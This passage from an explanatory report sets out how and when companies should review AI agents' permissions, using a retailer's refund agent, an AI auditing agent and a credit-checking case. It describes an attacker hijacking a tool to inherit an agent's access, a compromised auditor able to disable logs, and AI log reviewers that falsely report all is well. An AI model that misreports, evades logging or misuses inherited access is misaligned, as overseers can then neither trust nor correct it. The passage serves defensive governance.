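| Somebody adds a tool or widens a permission | Permissions, reach and worst credible loss |
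| The agent gets a new source of data | Who can write to that source, and what the agent could then do with their text |
| Another agent starts reading something this agent writes | This agent's reach |
| Somebody changes a limit, or a supplier changes a default setting | Supervision and worst credible loss |
| The owner leaves | Purpose, authority and every standing approval |
| An incident or a near miss occurs | Everything, beginning with why the last review missed the cause |

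Under NIST's catalogue, companies notify account managers when somebody leaves, transfers or no longer needs access. A model upgrade like the one to Anthropic's incident-response agent wouldn't trigger those notices or AWS's alert. The retailer can catch such upgrades by setting an alert for changes to the model version recorded in its log.

The arrival of another agent is even easier to miss. If the retailer connects a purchasing agent to the task queue, the refund agent gains reach even though nobody has changed it. Whoever connects an agent to a shared resource should therefore notify the owners of every agent that can write to that resource.

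ASD's ACSC describes a similar failure in an invented company. The company gives an agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. A review when the company connected the tool, or when other agents began to rely on this one, would have been a chance to reduce the agent's access.

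### Who conducts the review

The agent's owner has to take part, because often nobody else knows whether a task still needs a permission. But the owner wants the agent to keep working, and may have promised savings from it. A security team is more likely to notice a dangerous combination of permissions, but it may not know that the accounts department needs a list of refunds each December. So the owner and the security team should review the agent together, with the security team recording the answers.

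Responsibility should be clear even in a joint review. Goli recommends a named owner for each question. The team that manages accounts might answer for identity, a risk owner for what the agent may do, the platform team for the limits that apply while it runs, and security operations for the logs. The manager who signs still answers for the agent as a whole.

Internal auditors should check the reviews, because they neither run the agents nor design the safeguards. They could pick five of the year's reviews, rebuild each permissions inventory from the systems and compare it with the one in the review pack. A retailer with no audit department could have the owner of one agent review another owner's agent, although colleagues who review each other's work may be lenient.

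An outside reviewer makes most sense when customers or regulators have to rely on the result, or when the worst credible loss would fall on people outside the company. The reviewer will depend on the company for access, as METR did in its assessment of AI developers, so the contract should let the reviewer choose the records and state publicly what the company withheld. Companies can't assume that existing supervision covers their agents. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) reports that the model-risk guidance US bank regulators revised in April 2026 explicitly excludes agentic AI.

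### An AI agent as auditor

A company with dozens of agents may want to have another agent review them. In *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), a security executive describes doing this at a healthcare technology company that ran nine agents. The auditing agent, named Tony, could log in to all nine machines. It looked for exposed keys, unsafe file permissions and differences between the machines' security settings, and checked that every agent had the current rules against prompt injection.

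Tony's first audit, on 11 March 2026, found four high-severity problems. One agent's startup file contained twelve credentials, another's contained a cloud key, and on two machines any program could read a configuration file. Tony's automated procedures fixed all four the same day, and a further check confirmed the fixes. Four medium-severity findings remained open. Six of the nine machines had no finding above low severity.

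This shows that automated checks can find and fix serious mistakes quickly. It's weaker evidence that the auditor has to be an AI agent, because an ordinary script could probably have found credentials in a startup file or a file anyone could read. The audit also didn't cover the harder questions of a review, such as whether each agent was authorized to do what it did.

Maiti calls one serious risk of this arrangement the "audit agent paradox". An auditing agent needs more access than the agents it checks, which makes it the most valuable target. An attacker who took over Tony could log in to every machine and reach everything the audited agents could. The company limited Tony's account to managing the machines and kept a log of its actions that Tony could not change or delete. But Tony could configure audit logging, so a reviewer would still need to check which other logs an attacker could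 switch off.

Maiti suggests separating the program that looks for problems from the one that fixes them, or using scanners that aren't agents. The separation seems worth the trouble. At the retailer, a scanner could read settings and logs but not change them, and a person would approve each fix. A scanner that could read every log would still have access to a lot of customer data, so it would need its own row in the inventory and its own review.

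An AI agent also can't sign off a review. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* states that AI systems can't take on responsibility and shouldn't give management approval, although they may supply information for the decision. One named person should answer for what each system does. PCI SSC also warns that AI systems reviewing logs may keep reporting that everything is fine when it isn't. If the retailer uses a model to prepare the evidence pack, it should plant a few known problems in the logs and check whether the model's summary mentions them.

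### Permissions as evidence for regulators

In a regulated business, an excessive permission can count against the company even if the agent never uses it. Guda and colleagues worked on agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. The agents retrieved credit records, verified documents and looked up the lender's policies. The lender had given them broad service accounts because its access system was designed for employees with job descriptions and could not limit an account to one agent's task.

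An access review found that those accounts had permissions no role justified, though nobody had misused them. The lender still had to show auditors that an agent could not have gone beyond its task. For this purpose, the permissions inventory and a record of refused test calls are stronger evidence than a year of clean logs, which show only that the agent stayed within its task.

Internal audit later found a problem that the system's monitoring had missed. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agent couldn't use the new policy until a person approved it. In the meantime, the agent kept applying the old one, so customers went through a check they no longer needed. The monitoring detected nothing abnormal because the agent was following the policy it had. To find the problem, someone had to compare that policy with the compliance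 team's current one.

Guda and colleagues propose treating a policy awaiting approval as a warning and sending the cases it affects to people. That would keep the approval step without letting its delay affect customers unnoticed. The retailer could have the same problem if it changed the refund rules on its website but forgot to update the agent's written instructions.

### Periodic reviews and run-time limits

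The case against quarterly reviews is that they are too infrequent. An agent can lose $2.88 million in four hours, and a quarter has nearly 2,200 hours. A review can't stop a runaway agent or recall a leaked file. Clinton argues that a risk register reviewed quarterly can't govern systems that change faster than the company can document the risks, and recommends automating the process.

On this view, companies should spend their money on run-time limits, which act while the agent is working: spending caps, checks on each tool call, and monitors that can cut off access. Monitoring has also clearly worked in at least one case. According to Goli, UK AISI's staff contained its July incident within an hour of spotting unusual traffic leaving a test system.

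This objection is right about prevention, and if the retailer could afford only the daily cap or a year of reviews, it should buy the cap. But somebody chose the cap of $20,000, and that choice can become wrong. Legitimate refunds come to about $14,000 a day. If sales double before Christmas, those refunds reach $28,000, and the payment system starts refusing customers with genuine claims. If a manager then raises the cap to $100,000 and nobody remembers to lower it in January, the largest possible daily loss is five times what the finance director accepted, even though the payment system has enforced the cap correctly throughout.

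Checks on individual tool calls have the same weakness. ASD's ACSC notes that an outdated list of allowed actions can give an agent access beyond what the company intended. Guda and colleagues prove that their software check passes a case exactly when the case satisfies five rules, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the permissions and approved policies the check consults are correct. If somebody gives an agent the wrong role, the check will approve actions it should refuse, so a person still needs to review the role.

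Some of that work can be automated. The retailer could set each temporary increase in the cap to expire after a week, and set an alert for any limit that differs from the one the finance director signed. Software can't decide whether the company can still bear a $20,000 loss, or whether the agent should still be paying refunds. Companies need limits to control what the agent does between reviews, and they need to check at each review that those limits still suit it.

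### Evidence that reviews reduce incidents

No published study seems to compare how often incidents occur at companies that do and don't review their agents. The standards do give reasons for reviews. For instance, WithPCI, which reproduces the PCI DSS rule for programs' accounts, explains that reviews can detect excessive access left over after a system's functions change. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many incidents reviews prevent.

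The healthcare and financial cases show that reviews find real faults and that companies then fix them. Neither account includes incident rates from before and after. Both were written by people who had worked on the systems, and they would have had less to write about if a review had found nothing. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps run only from 3 February to 11 March, too short a period to show a fall in rare incidents.

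Measuring the effect of reviews properly would take thousands of agents. Suppose 2% of agents have a serious incident each quarter and reviews would cut this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a single quarter, a study would need about 2,300 agents with reviews and 2,300 without. A large cloud provider might be able to run such a study across its customers, but the retailer has only two agents and could not.

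The retailer can still measure whether its reviews find problems and lead to fixes. It can count the unneeded permissions each review finds, the days between a decision and a successful test of the change, and the share of planted problems that reviewers notice. If the number of unneeded permissions falls, the retailer may be managing access better, or reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Better management is the more likely explanation if reviewers still notice the planted problems.
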